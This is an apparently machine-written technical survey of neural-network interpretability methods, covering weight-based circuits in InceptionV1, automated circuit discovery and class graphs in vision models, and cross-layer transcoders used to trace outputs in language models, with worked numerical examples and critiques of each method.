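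The other three arguments concern connections. The weights into the units look like a procedure for detecting curves. Later units that take input from these units respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand to detect curves, following the procedure they had read from InceptionV1. Its units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the original units, across a range of radii and orientations.

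This is good evidence that the procedure is sufficient to produce the behaviour, because someone who had misread the weights would probably not have ended up with a working copy. It doesn't show that the other weights are irrelevant, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller ones. Those weights might matter more for photographs than for clean drawings.

### Dog heads and cars

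Further into the network, two mirrored groups of units respond to dog heads, one to heads facing left and the other to heads facing right. The two pathways run side by side for three layers, inhibiting each other at each step, and then both excite units that respond to a head facing either way. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. A simplified version of the circuit is

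L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), head = L + R

The value of head is 1 if only one of l and r is 1, and 0 if both are. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that supports both directions equally would therefore not activate the last unit. The real circuit is probably less strict, and Olah and colleagues say only that it has some of the properties of an exclusive "or".

The slices also contain spatial detail. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and the earlier head unit excites them only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the excitatory regions for the two head orientations extend from the centre in different directions, so snouts from both kinds of head converge on the same point.

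All of this fits together well, but the evidence consists of weights and pictures. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights but report no result. They also mention that eyes, fur and other parts of a head influence the later units through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. We can't tell from their diagram how much of the final response depends on the two pathways.

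The car unit in mixed4c combines units from the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights favour windows positioned above wheels. The images for each position of its filter show the same arrangement. They are a useful check because they take all the input channels into account instead of a selected few, but they come from the same weights, so they aren't independent evidence. A stronger test would be to set the wheel channel to zero, or turn a photograph of a car upside down, and see whether the car unit's activation falls as expected from the weights. Researchers have run many tests like these on the curve units, so the reading of their weights is much better supported than the reading for dogs or cars.

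### Layers that are not adjacent

Many of these diagrams already skip a layer. In many places, InceptionV1 uses a 1-by-1 convolution to reduce the number of channels before applying a larger filter. The channels in this bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things, so Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and show the connection to the wider layer before the bottleneck, ignoring the ReLU in between.

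Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. The expanded weight from a unit a to a unit c two layers later is

w(a → c) = Σ over b of w(a → b) · w(b → c)

where b runs over the units in the layer between them. In a convolutional network, the sum also runs over positions, so two successive 3-by-3 filters give a 5-by-5 slice. To connect layers that are further apart, one multiplies the weights along every path and adds up the products. In practice, Voss and colleagues replace each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and let the software compute the gradient.

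Expanded weights can make a unit easier to understand. Unit 208 in mixed3b responds to patches that are black and white at the centre. Its strongest inputs come from several mixed3a units that each distinguish black and white from colour, but their combined effect is hard to see from their slices. The expanded weights from the layer before mixed3a show that together these units detect an absence of colour in the centre.

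Dropping the ReLUs can also hide a connection. Let a1 and a2 be two activations that are never negative, and let

b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2), b2 = ReLU(a1 − a2), c = b1 − b2

The expanded weight from a1 to c is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the expanded weight from a2 is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so a diagram would show c as depending only on a2. This is correct when a1 is larger than a2, because both ReLUs then pass on their inputs and c = 2a2. But if a2 is larger, b2 is zero and c = a1 + a2, so c depends on a1 too. For example, with a2 = 3, raising a1 from 1 to 2 raises c from 4 to 5, while the expanded weights give 6 both times.

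Voss and colleagues describe a case in InceptionV1 where two opposite effects cancel. Some units in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Unit 345 in mixed3b detects such boundaries whichever side the texture is on. Fine texture on the left excites one group of its inputs and inhibits the other, so the expanded weights from the texture units two layers back largely cancel out, even though those units can strongly excite or inhibit the detector, depending on the rest of the image. The simplified dog circuit has the same problem. The expanded weight from l to head is 1 − 1 = 0, although a left-facing head activates the last unit fully.

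One remedy is to compute the gradient for a particular image, with the ReLUs left in place. Another is to find the largest gradient that any input could produce. For a1 and c this would be 1, which shows the link but not how often a2 exceeds a1 in real images. Voss and colleagues also suggest collecting gradients over many images and sorting them into a few typical cases. The methods that depend on images give up some of the appeal of reading weights, which is that the weights are the same for every input.

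### Units with several meanings

The main objection to weight diagrams is that many units are in superposition and have no single meaning. For example, the layer after the car unit, mixed4d, spreads the response to cars over dog units, so a slice from the car unit to one of these dog units would seem to show that a car is part of a dog.

The diagrams for the layer after that would be equally confusing. Suppose one unit responds to spaniels or cars, another responds to terriers or cars, and a later unit computes

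car = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1)

A car activates both u1 and u2 with strength 1, so the later unit outputs 1. A single dog activates only one of them, so the output is 0. This recovers the car feature unless the photograph contains both a spaniel and a terrier. But someone who labelled u1 and u2 from their strongest examples might see only two dog units with positive weights to a car unit. We need both weights to interpret either one, and real features may be spread over many more units.

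The weights are still attractive. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes them as the most natural components for explaining a network in a way that holds in every context. To keep this advantage, researchers who study language models often compute virtual weights between learned features instead of neurons.

Small weights are another difficulty. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and admit they don't know how much of the explanation is in the many small ones. A thousand weights of 0.01 can together contribute as much as ten weights of 1. If the network spreads features over many units, some of those small weights may be part of a meaningful pattern, and a diagram of the strongest connections would leave them out.

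Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few nonzero weights might be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, have since trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a simple task didn't require. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, joined by a small number of connections that are straightforward to interpret. This is encouraging, but the method requires training a different kind of network and doesn't make the weights of an existing image classifier easier to read.

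### Finding circuits automatically

Reading slices by hand is slow, and the largest image networks have far too many. Automated methods instead score units or connections on a set of images and keep the important ones, which together form a circuit. They usually measure influence on those images, so their results are less general than the weights but can account for nonlinearities.

According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extended automated circuit discovery to vision models in 2024 and showed that editing the resulting circuits could change predictions and make a model more robust. Their method scores the links between layers by multiplying activations by gradients, and produces one circuit from a few example images.

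In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for several circuits in a single image. They start from each unit whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1 per cent of its activations over the whole dataset. They set that unit to zero and measure how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. They link two units if the fall is exceptionally large and if the units share more than the average number of the images that activate them most strongly. They then repeat the process from the newly linked units. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

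The procedure would miss some of what people found by hand in InceptionV1. It counts only falls in activation, so it leaves out inhibition, which is essential to the accounts of the curve units and the dog heads. The rule about shared images also favours features that persist from one layer to the next over features that combine into new ones. For example, a window unit might respond most strongly to houses and share few of its top images with a car unit that depends on it.

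Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting all their units to zero. For ResNet-50, this lowered the average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66, and removing units from outside the circuits only to 16.12. The effect was weaker for MobileNetV3, a smaller network, where the score fell from 17.34 to 12.95, compared with 15.01 when random units were removed. This comparison favors the method, because the circuits start from units that are unusually active on the image, while most random units are not. Removing equally active units that lack the links would be a fairer baseline.

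A second test removed links from the last block of ResNet-50 in order of their scores. Performance fell steadily, though removing the links chosen by the method of Rajaram and colleagues had a slightly larger effect. In a user study of 33 people, more than 90 per cent found the links appropriate, but this is better evidence that the links look plausible than that the network relies on them.

The circuits may still help explain a particular error. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues raised the score of the correct class either by switching off a circuit whose units respond to soccer balls or by amplifying one related to schipperkes. These interventions test the explanation directly, at least for this image.

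*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes Vi-CD, a method for vision transformers that selects connections instead of units. It is used to find a set of residual-stream connections that is sufficient for the model's behaviour on a class. The method uses activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a clean image and on a corrupted version that no longer shows the object. They then replace an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from the other and see how the output changes. The corruption has to remove the object without introducing strange patterns that the model might react to. Patching has an advantage over setting a unit to zero because the replacement value is one that the model produces for some image.

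A more basic problem is that the circuit may change with different examples of the same class. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the images, each of which leaves out any given image with a probability of 60 per cent. A unit stays in the circuit only if the runs show, with high confidence, that the method would include it for more than 95 per cent of such subsets.

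This leads to a guarantee. Suppose someone replaces one image. About 60 per cent of the subsets leave that image out, so the replacement can affect at most 40 per cent of them. The unit must then still appear in more than 95 − 40 = 55 per cent, which is a majority. In general, a majority survives r changes if

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55

where p is the probability of leaving an image out. With p = 0.6, this holds for one change but not for two. Five changes would require p to be about 0.89, which leaves the discovery method with only a ninth of the images in each run.

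For ResNet-101, another image classifier, the certified circuits were about half the size of the ordinary ones and more accurate on images of their own class (95 per cent compared with 83). The units the procedure dropped from the circuit for digital watches mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable units were harmful as well as unnecessary.

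The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because each circuit was tested only on images of the class it was built for. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The complete network, which has to distinguish all the classes, scored 78 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, it scored 7 per cent, while the certified circuits scored 94 per cent. If a circuit correctly classifies images that the network almost always gets wrong, it can't accurately represent how the network classifies them. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from a bias towards its own class.

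The certified circuits are also still too large to read. They keep about a third of the channels, or 344 in a layer of 1,024, and every connection between them. Two neighbouring layers of that size would have about 118,000 pairs of kept channels, and the procedure doesn't rank them.

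## Maps of the channels and concepts behind an image class

A class graph shows only the channels or concepts that matter across many images of one class, such as "tow truck", and the strongest links between them. It is meant to be easier to read than a circuit with hundreds of channels in each layer. To build a class graph, researchers measure links on individual images, combine the measurements and discard nearly all of the result. Their choices at each step affect what a reader can learn from the graph.

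### Groups of neurons

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a system that reduces the number of nodes by grouping neurons. It computes each neuron's average activation on every class and groups neurons with similar averages. For example, a neuron that averages 5 on cars, 0 on cats and 4 on trucks would probably share a group with one that averages 5, 0 and 5, even if the first responds to wheels and the second to windscreens.

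Each link between two groups has separate averages for its positive and negative weights, so that weights of opposite sign don't cancel out.

CNNVis helped one researcher find out why a variant of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had stopped learning. The diagram showed that most of the network's weights were negative, and that more and more neurons had zero activation on every class as depth increased. Each layer multiplied inputs that were never negative by mostly negative weights, so most of the sums were negative and the ReLUs set them to zero. A neuron whose output is always zero doesn't update its weights, so training couldn't fix the problem. The researcher added a step that rescales each layer's values before the ReLU, and the error fell to 9.43 per cent.

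CNNVis bases its links on the weights, so a group of neurons can have a thick line to the next layer even if no image of a class activates it. Hohman and colleagues add that the system did not scale to large datasets with many classes.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) instead measured links between channels on data, multiplying a channel's activation by the gradient to estimate its effect on a later channel. A user could select a channel in GoogLeNet and see which earlier channels contributed most to it on a given photograph.

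They also grouped neurons using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method arranges a layer's activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates the table with a few groups. Each group combines a pattern of channels with a pattern of positions. For example, suppose three positions have the activations (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first two rows are multiples of (1, 2, 0), so two groups are enough. One contains the first two channels at the first two positions, and the other contains the third channel at the third position.

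These groups describe one image, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns against reusing them on another. Relating the groups at different layers was also difficult. The researchers tried dividing each activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute size of its effect on each, but they were not confident that this was the best approach. For example, an activation of 6 with effects of 2 and −1 on two groups would contribute 4 to the first and 2 to the second, although it inhibits the second. Neither system, then, could summarise how thousands of photographs of one class pass through a large network.

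### How SUMMIT builds a class graph

Hohman and colleagues designed SUMMIT to map the channels and concepts behind an image class in InceptionV1, using the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. They call the resulting map an attribution graph. Other researchers later gave the same name to prompt graphs, which trace a language model's output on one prompt.

SUMMIT first selects channels for each photograph. It takes each channel's maximum activation over all positions, then records channels, starting with the strongest, until their maxima add up to more than 3 per cent of the sum of all the layer's maxima. Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the mean because a feature that fills only a small part of the image would have a low mean.

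Suppose the maxima in a layer add up to 1,000 on each of two photographs. On the first, the three strongest channels are wheel with 14, window with 11 and road with 9. Their combined share rises from 1.4 to 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, so SUMMIT records all three. On the second, the wheel channel has 40, or 4 per cent, so SUMMIT records only that one. The counts are then 2 for wheel, 1 for window and 1 for road. This example follows the written description of the procedure. Under the formula printed beside it, SUMMIT would stop before the threshold and record nothing for the second photograph.

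The next step links the channels. Each earlier channel, convolved with its kernel slice, adds its own map of contributions to a later channel. SUMMIT takes the largest value in this map as the influence:

influence of i on j = maximum over positions of (channel i convolved with its slice for j)

For each photograph, SUMMIT records the five earlier channels that most influence each later channel. It then counts how often each earlier channel appears in that top five across all photographs of the class. Some paths in InceptionV1 pass through an inner layer, and SUMMIT gives such a path the strength of the weaker of its two links.

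The table shows the count for one later channel, with a top two instead of a top five. For simplicity, each earlier channel contributes the same amount at every position.

| Earlier channel | Influence, image 1 | Influence, image 2 | Influence, image 3 | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Window | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Road | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky | −12 | −12 | −12 | 0 |

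SUMMIT then combines the two kinds of count with personalised PageRank. PageRank is a method for ranking web pages that imagines someone following links at random. In SUMMIT, the walker usually moves from one channel to another along a link, with probabilities proportional to the link counts. Otherwise, the walker jumps to a new channel, with probabilities based on the activation counts. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

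score(v) = (1 − d) p(v) + d Σ_u score(u) · w(u, v) / W(u)

Here d is the probability of following a link, often 0.85. The term p(v) is the probability of jumping to channel v, w(u, v) is the count for the link between u and v, and W(u) is the total count for all of u's links. Before computing p, Hohman and colleagues divide each layer's activation counts by the layer's highest count, which puts the layers on the same scale.

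A channel with an activation count of zero can still get a high score if important channels link to it. If it receives half the link weight of a channel that scores 0.02, it gains 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0085 from that channel alone.

After 100 iterations, SUMMIT keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until they account for 7.5 per cent of the layer's total score. The display shows a feature visualization of each channel it keeps, sized by its activation count, and the thickness of each line represents the link count. A workstation with eight graphics processors took less than a day to produce the graphs for all 1,000 classes.

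### What the graphs contained

The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, surprisingly had no fish or water channels in its early layers but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, and they responded to the fish's body but not to its eyes, face or fins. One channel seemed to detect "hands holding fish". Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish.

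They compared this with the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. The graph for the lionfish class had no channels for people, but it also had few for parts of a fish. Most of its channels responded to textures such as stripes and quills, and these channels fed into one for orange fish near the end of the network.

The activation counts can also show which classes are similar at each depth. In the early layers, "horsecart" was closest to machines such as harvesters and snowploughs. It moved closer to bison and wild boar in the middle layers, then back towards machines in the final layers. Black bears and brown bears shared many channels in mixed4c, but their graphs later split into separate channels for black and brown fur and faces.

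Classes also differed in how many channels they used. In mixed5a, "strawberry" had a few large channels, while "drum" had many smaller ones. Hohman and colleagues noticed that "zebra" and a few other classes relied on only a few channels even in the middle layers. They suggested, but did not test, that a network might classify such images before reaching its last layer.

Five uninformative channels in the first two layers appeared in the graphs of many classes. One of them responded to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues removed all five and rebuilt every graph. This fixed the worst cases, but the activation count still measures only how strongly a channel responds to photographs of a class, not whether it responds more strongly to that class than to others.

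### What the counts leave out

In SUMMIT, the class only determines which photographs go into the graph. The graph ends at the last mixed layer and does not use the network's score for the class. The tench graph therefore shows what is active when InceptionV1 processes photographs labelled "tench". Most of those photographs contain hands, so hand channels would be active even if they had no effect on the classification.

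If the "hands holding fish" channel added 2 to the score for every fish, including tench, it would contribute to the tench score but wouldn't help the network choose between tench and other fish. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people detectors to represent tench. This is plausible, because hands would help to identify a tench in the training photographs. To confirm it, researchers would need to set the hand channels to zero, or use photographs of tench without people, and check whether the tench score falls more than the scores of other classes.

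The links also have problems. The wheel channel gets the thickest line, but setting it to zero has little or no effect on the later channel in the table, which adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU. On images 1 and 3 the sum is 5 + 4 + 1 − 12 = −2, so the later channel outputs zero with or without the wheel channel. On image 2 the sum is 34, and setting the wheel channel to zero lowers it only to 29.

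By contrast, setting the road channel to zero on image 2 reduces the later channel to zero, but road has a count of only 1. The sky channel has no line, although removing it would raise the later channel from 0 to 10 on images 1 and 3. The two thickest lines thus belong to the two channels that matter least. If the sky channel were inactive at even one position, its maximum would be 0, the same as if it had no inhibitory effect anywhere.

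Hohman and colleagues report that changing the thresholds had little effect on their results when they used many images. But more images would not correct these errors, because the maximum hides inhibition on every image and an influence of 40 adds no more to the count than an influence of 4. SUMMIT also records five inputs for each later channel on every image, even if that channel is inactive, so an inactive channel would accumulate 6,000 counts over a class of 1,200 images. The activation counts make such a channel less likely to reach the final graph, but they don't correct the links of a channel that is active on only some of the images.

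Kwon and colleagues avoid some of these problems by setting channels to zero. On image 1 in the example, this would correctly give the wheel channel no influence, but their method would still miss the sky channel because it ignores inhibition. They also test one channel at a time, since testing every combination would take far too long.

Testing one channel at a time can make a useful channel look unnecessary. If a channel that detects hands and one that detects scales each provide enough evidence for "tench", removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both might change it. So even if a channel affects the next layer, the network may not need it to predict the class.

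### Concepts in place of channels

Each node in a SUMMIT graph is a single channel, so a channel with several meanings can appear in the graphs of unrelated classes. NeuroCartography, a later system, groups channels that detect the same concept. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses directions that combine all the channels in a layer. It needs 50 images of a class but no concept labels.

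Kowal and colleagues first divide each image into segments, starting at the last of the chosen layers. They group positions with similar activations at that layer, then divide each group using the activations of the chosen layer before that one. A segment that covers a truck at the last layer might split into a wheel and a cab at the layer before.

They then black out everything outside each segment to remove the influence of the surroundings, enlarge the segment to the size of the image and run it through the network again. For each layer, they average the resulting activations over positions and sort the segments from all 50 images into 25 clusters. They discard clusters with too few images as noise, and the centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

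To score a link, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of an earlier concept's segments from those of random images. The classifier gives a direction v that points towards the concept. For each segment x of a later concept, they then check whether moving the earlier activations slightly along v would bring the later activations closer to the later concept's centre q:

S(x) = −∇‖f(a) − q‖ · v

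Here a is the earlier layer's activation for segment x, f stands for the layers in between, and the gradient is with respect to a. The link's strength is the share of segments for which S(x) is positive. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from their formula, but they explain that a positive score should mean moving closer. They repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drop links whose strength doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

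Unlike SUMMIT's measure, this one accounts for nonlinearities, and a score near 0 can indicate that the earlier concept works against the later one. However, it ignores the size of an effect, and using the cluster's centre as the target can obscure how the later layer depends on the earlier concept. Suppose the later layer has a single unit y = 2a, and the four segments of a concept give y the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the centre is 5. Increasing a moves the first two segments closer to the centre and the other two further away, so the link scores 0.5 even though a completely determines y. The score would also be 0.5 if y were 20a or −2a.

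For any linear map between the layers, the score is the share of segments that lie below the average in the direction that v produces. Real networks are not linear, so their scores can carry more information. But this limitation may be one reason why the links between ResNet-50's hidden layers averaged between 0.41 and 0.55. The links from its last layer to the class averaged 0.92, but Kowal and colleagues score those links by whether moving along v would raise the class score, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

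### Testing the concept maps

Kowal and colleagues test each part of their method. Its segments grow with depth, from 4 per cent of the image in the first of four ResNet-50 layers to 48 per cent in the last, much as the units' receptive fields do. They acknowledge that the method produces this growth by design. An older method that segments images by colour gives segments of about 2 per cent at every layer.

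To test the concepts, they subtract a multiple of one randomly chosen concept direction at each of four layers while the network processes an image. Accuracy falls faster than when they subtract random directions, which shows that the concept directions matter for the network's predictions. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. In a layer that ends with a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, and so is every entry of a cluster's centre. Subtracting the centre therefore reduces activity across the layer, while subtracting a random direction raises some channels and lowers others. The centre of another class's concept would be a harder baseline to beat.

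To test the links, they compute the average strength of all paths from a concept to the class, then add up the class scores that the network gives to each of the concept's segments on its own. The two quantities are positively correlated in several convolutional networks and transformers. But later concepts have larger segments, which contain more evidence for the class, and their paths include fewer of the weaker links between hidden layers. Depth alone could therefore produce a correlation when concepts from different layers are compared. A more direct test would be to suppress an early concept and measure whether the later concepts weaken in the order that the links predict.

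The maps are often easy to understand. In the "tow truck" map of VGG16, an older convolutional network, concepts for wheels and asphalt in one layer combine into "wheel on the road" in the next. GoogLeNet's map for "jay" has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays in its last layer. Both maps also have strong links from the background to the class.

Kowal and colleagues also compared maps for different architectures over 50 classes. Early layers had more concepts, and almost every network ended with about two, usually an object and its background. The number of links per concept tended to fall with depth in convolutional networks and stayed roughly constant in transformers until the last layer. Transformers also had more varied links from the last layer to the class. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why transformers classify images better, though the maps do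 not test this.

In maps that include every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network. These counts partly depend on the procedure, which starts with 25 clusters in each layer, so no layer can have more than 25 concepts. It also divides the segments of later layers to produce those of earlier ones, which gives the early layers more segments to cluster. The decline in later layers may be real, but confirming it would require repeating the count with other limits and other ways of dividing the images.

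Concept maps can suggest why a network makes a mistake. When ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues compared segments of the photograph with the concepts in the maps for both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. They conclude that these segments may have caused the error. A simple test would be to cover the hood and see whether the prediction changes.

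This additional detail takes more computation. A map of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and a map of every layer takes about 36 hours, while SUMMIT produces a graph for one class in a few minutes. Kwon and colleagues also object that VCC's concepts don't correspond to specific parts of the network, which makes it hard to say where a concept arises. That is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to edit the network, but a map of single channels can't represent a concept spread over many channels.

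### Concepts shared by all classes

VCC finds concepts for one class at a time, so the maps for "tricycle" and "rickshaw" may each have a separate concept for wheels. Some recent methods instead learn one set of concepts from the whole dataset.

*CFM* (2026) describes a graph of this kind based on which concepts are active together. A general concept becomes the parent of a more specific one, such as "turtle shell", if it is nearly always active when the specific one is. The method requires concepts that respond to well-defined places in the image. Otherwise "field" might become a parent of "cow" because cows often stand in fields. Since the links only record which concepts occur together, they don't show how the network computes them.

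*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) instead links concepts at different layers by their effects. It samples one position from each of 50,000 images, favoring positions that contribute more to the network's output, and uses clustering or sparse autoencoders to find concepts in the activations at those positions. The same concepts can therefore appear for any class, and the links can be traced for a single image. However, the sampling makes the method less likely to find concepts that mainly count against a class.

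To label a concept, the method computes which pixels caused it to be active at a given position. Cropping the image around that position would often be misleading in a transformer, because attention can bring in information from distant parts of the image.

For the links, they compared several measures by removing or restoring earlier concepts and observing later ones. Integrated gradients gave the most faithful results. This method starts from a baseline activation a₀, often zero, and averages the gradient along a straight line to the actual activation a:

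effect = (a − a₀) × average gradient between a₀ and a

Suppose a later unit computes y = min(a, 1), and a is 2. The ordinary gradient is 0, because a small change in a has no effect on y. But as a goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying the change in a by this average gives an effect of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much y rises along the path.

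Integrated gradients would also improve on SUMMIT's counts in the example with four channels. On image 2, with a baseline of zero, the effects are 5 for wheel, 1 for window, 40 for road and −12 for sky, so the inhibition is visible. On images 1 and 3, the later channel is inactive along the whole path, so every effect is 0, including that of the sky channel, even though the sky channel keeps the later channel inactive.

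## Tracing one output through all layers with a replacement model

Integrated gradients follow an effect along a whole path because the computation between two layers isn't linear. Another approach, for language models, is to replace some of the nonlinear parts with a simpler model, hold the others fixed, and study the result on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces a prompt graph, which contains the features active on the prompt and gives each link a number for how much one feature contributed to another.

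### A transcoder that writes to many layers

With ordinary transcoders, a feature that several layers amplify appears as a new node at each of them. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP block, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

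ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

The JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has one encoder direction (a row of E_ℓ) but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The research model has 17 MLP blocks, so a feature that reads at the third block has 15 decoder directions.

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c ‖d_{i,ℓ}‖ a_{i,ℓ} )

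where d_{i,ℓ} is all the decoder directions of one feature joined into a single long vector, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore costs about λ however strong it is, and the penalty roughly counts active features.

The extra decoders take a lot of compute to train. Seventeen separate transcoders need 17 decoder matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder for the same model needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. For Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training two million features would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. But a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance, and with equal compute it did as well as separate transcoders or better, depending on the measure. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026)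 have since released an open library for this training. They trained 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer language model, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged. The largest one for the research model had ten million features, with an average of 88 active per token. It predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

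### Making direct effects linear

A model that picks a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which applies to one prompt only. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who adapt the construction to image generators, describe three substitutions:

1. Normalization. Before a block reads the stream, the network divides it by a measure of its size. The local model keeps this divisor at the value it had on the prompt.
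2. Attention. The local model also keeps the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from each of the others.
3. MLP blocks. The transcoder replaces each block, and the local model adds back the transcoder's error on this prompt as a constant.

The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder with no features would produce the same match, because the error terms would supply everything.

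With these substitutions, an early feature's activation has a linear direct effect on the value compared with a later feature's threshold. When its attention weights are fixed, an attention head only applies a matrix to each token's residual stream and adds up fixed multiples of the results. Dividing by a fixed number is also linear, and so is the step from a feature's activation to the vectors it writes.

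The link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_{s,ℓ} · J_ℓ e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ adds up every route from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token at layer ℓ_t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, which appear in the graph as separate steps.

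Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has activation 4 and writes in two directions, and a head copies half of what the feature writes to the last token. Without this factor of 0.5, the products of the two directions with the direction the target reads would be 0.3 and 0.2. The link from the feature to the target is 4 × 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. If the activation doubled, the link in the local model would be exactly 2. In the original model, doubling the activation might also change the head's attention weights or the normalization, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

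Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the transcoder's errors and the most likely output tokens. The weights of the links into a feature add up to the feature's value before thresholding, apart from constants.

### An acronym, step by step

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model continues with "DAG", a single token. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features on each word activate features at the last token that promote that word's initial in the right position (D first, A second, G third). These activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole, partly through features that promote a completion starting with "DA". Each word's features also link directly to the output, through attention heads alone.

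Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to the N that has already appeared, also raise the score of "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph doesn't show because the attention weights are frozen.

Three features are active on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts of the word. They all feed the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand and treated each group as one node. To test the graph, they multiplied the activations in one group at a time by −1 and observed the effect on the other groups in the original model.

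Reversing the features for any of the three words weakened the features for that word's initial. The "DA" features weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was reversed, consistent with the graph. But reversing the features for the middle A hardly changed the score of "DAG", and a clear effect required a factor of −5. This is partly because the group for the middle A contains a single feature, while the group for the initial D contains six, and partly because that feature influences the output only through the "DA" features.

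### Choosing what to leave out

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the strength of a path is the product of its links, and the total over all paths between any two nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

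A node's influence is its total effect on the output over all paths. The procedure ranks nodes by influence, keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total, and then keeps the links that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence.

Suppose the output receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives 2 from each of R and S, and Q gets its only input from T. P has an influence of 0.75 and Q has 0.25. R and S each have half of P's influence, 0.375, and T has all of Q's, 0.25. The influences add up to 2, and P, R and S account for 75 per cent of that. Adding Q would take the share past 80 per cent, so the procedure drops Q and T. The pruned graph therefore shows no inhibition, even though Q lowers the output from 3 to 2.

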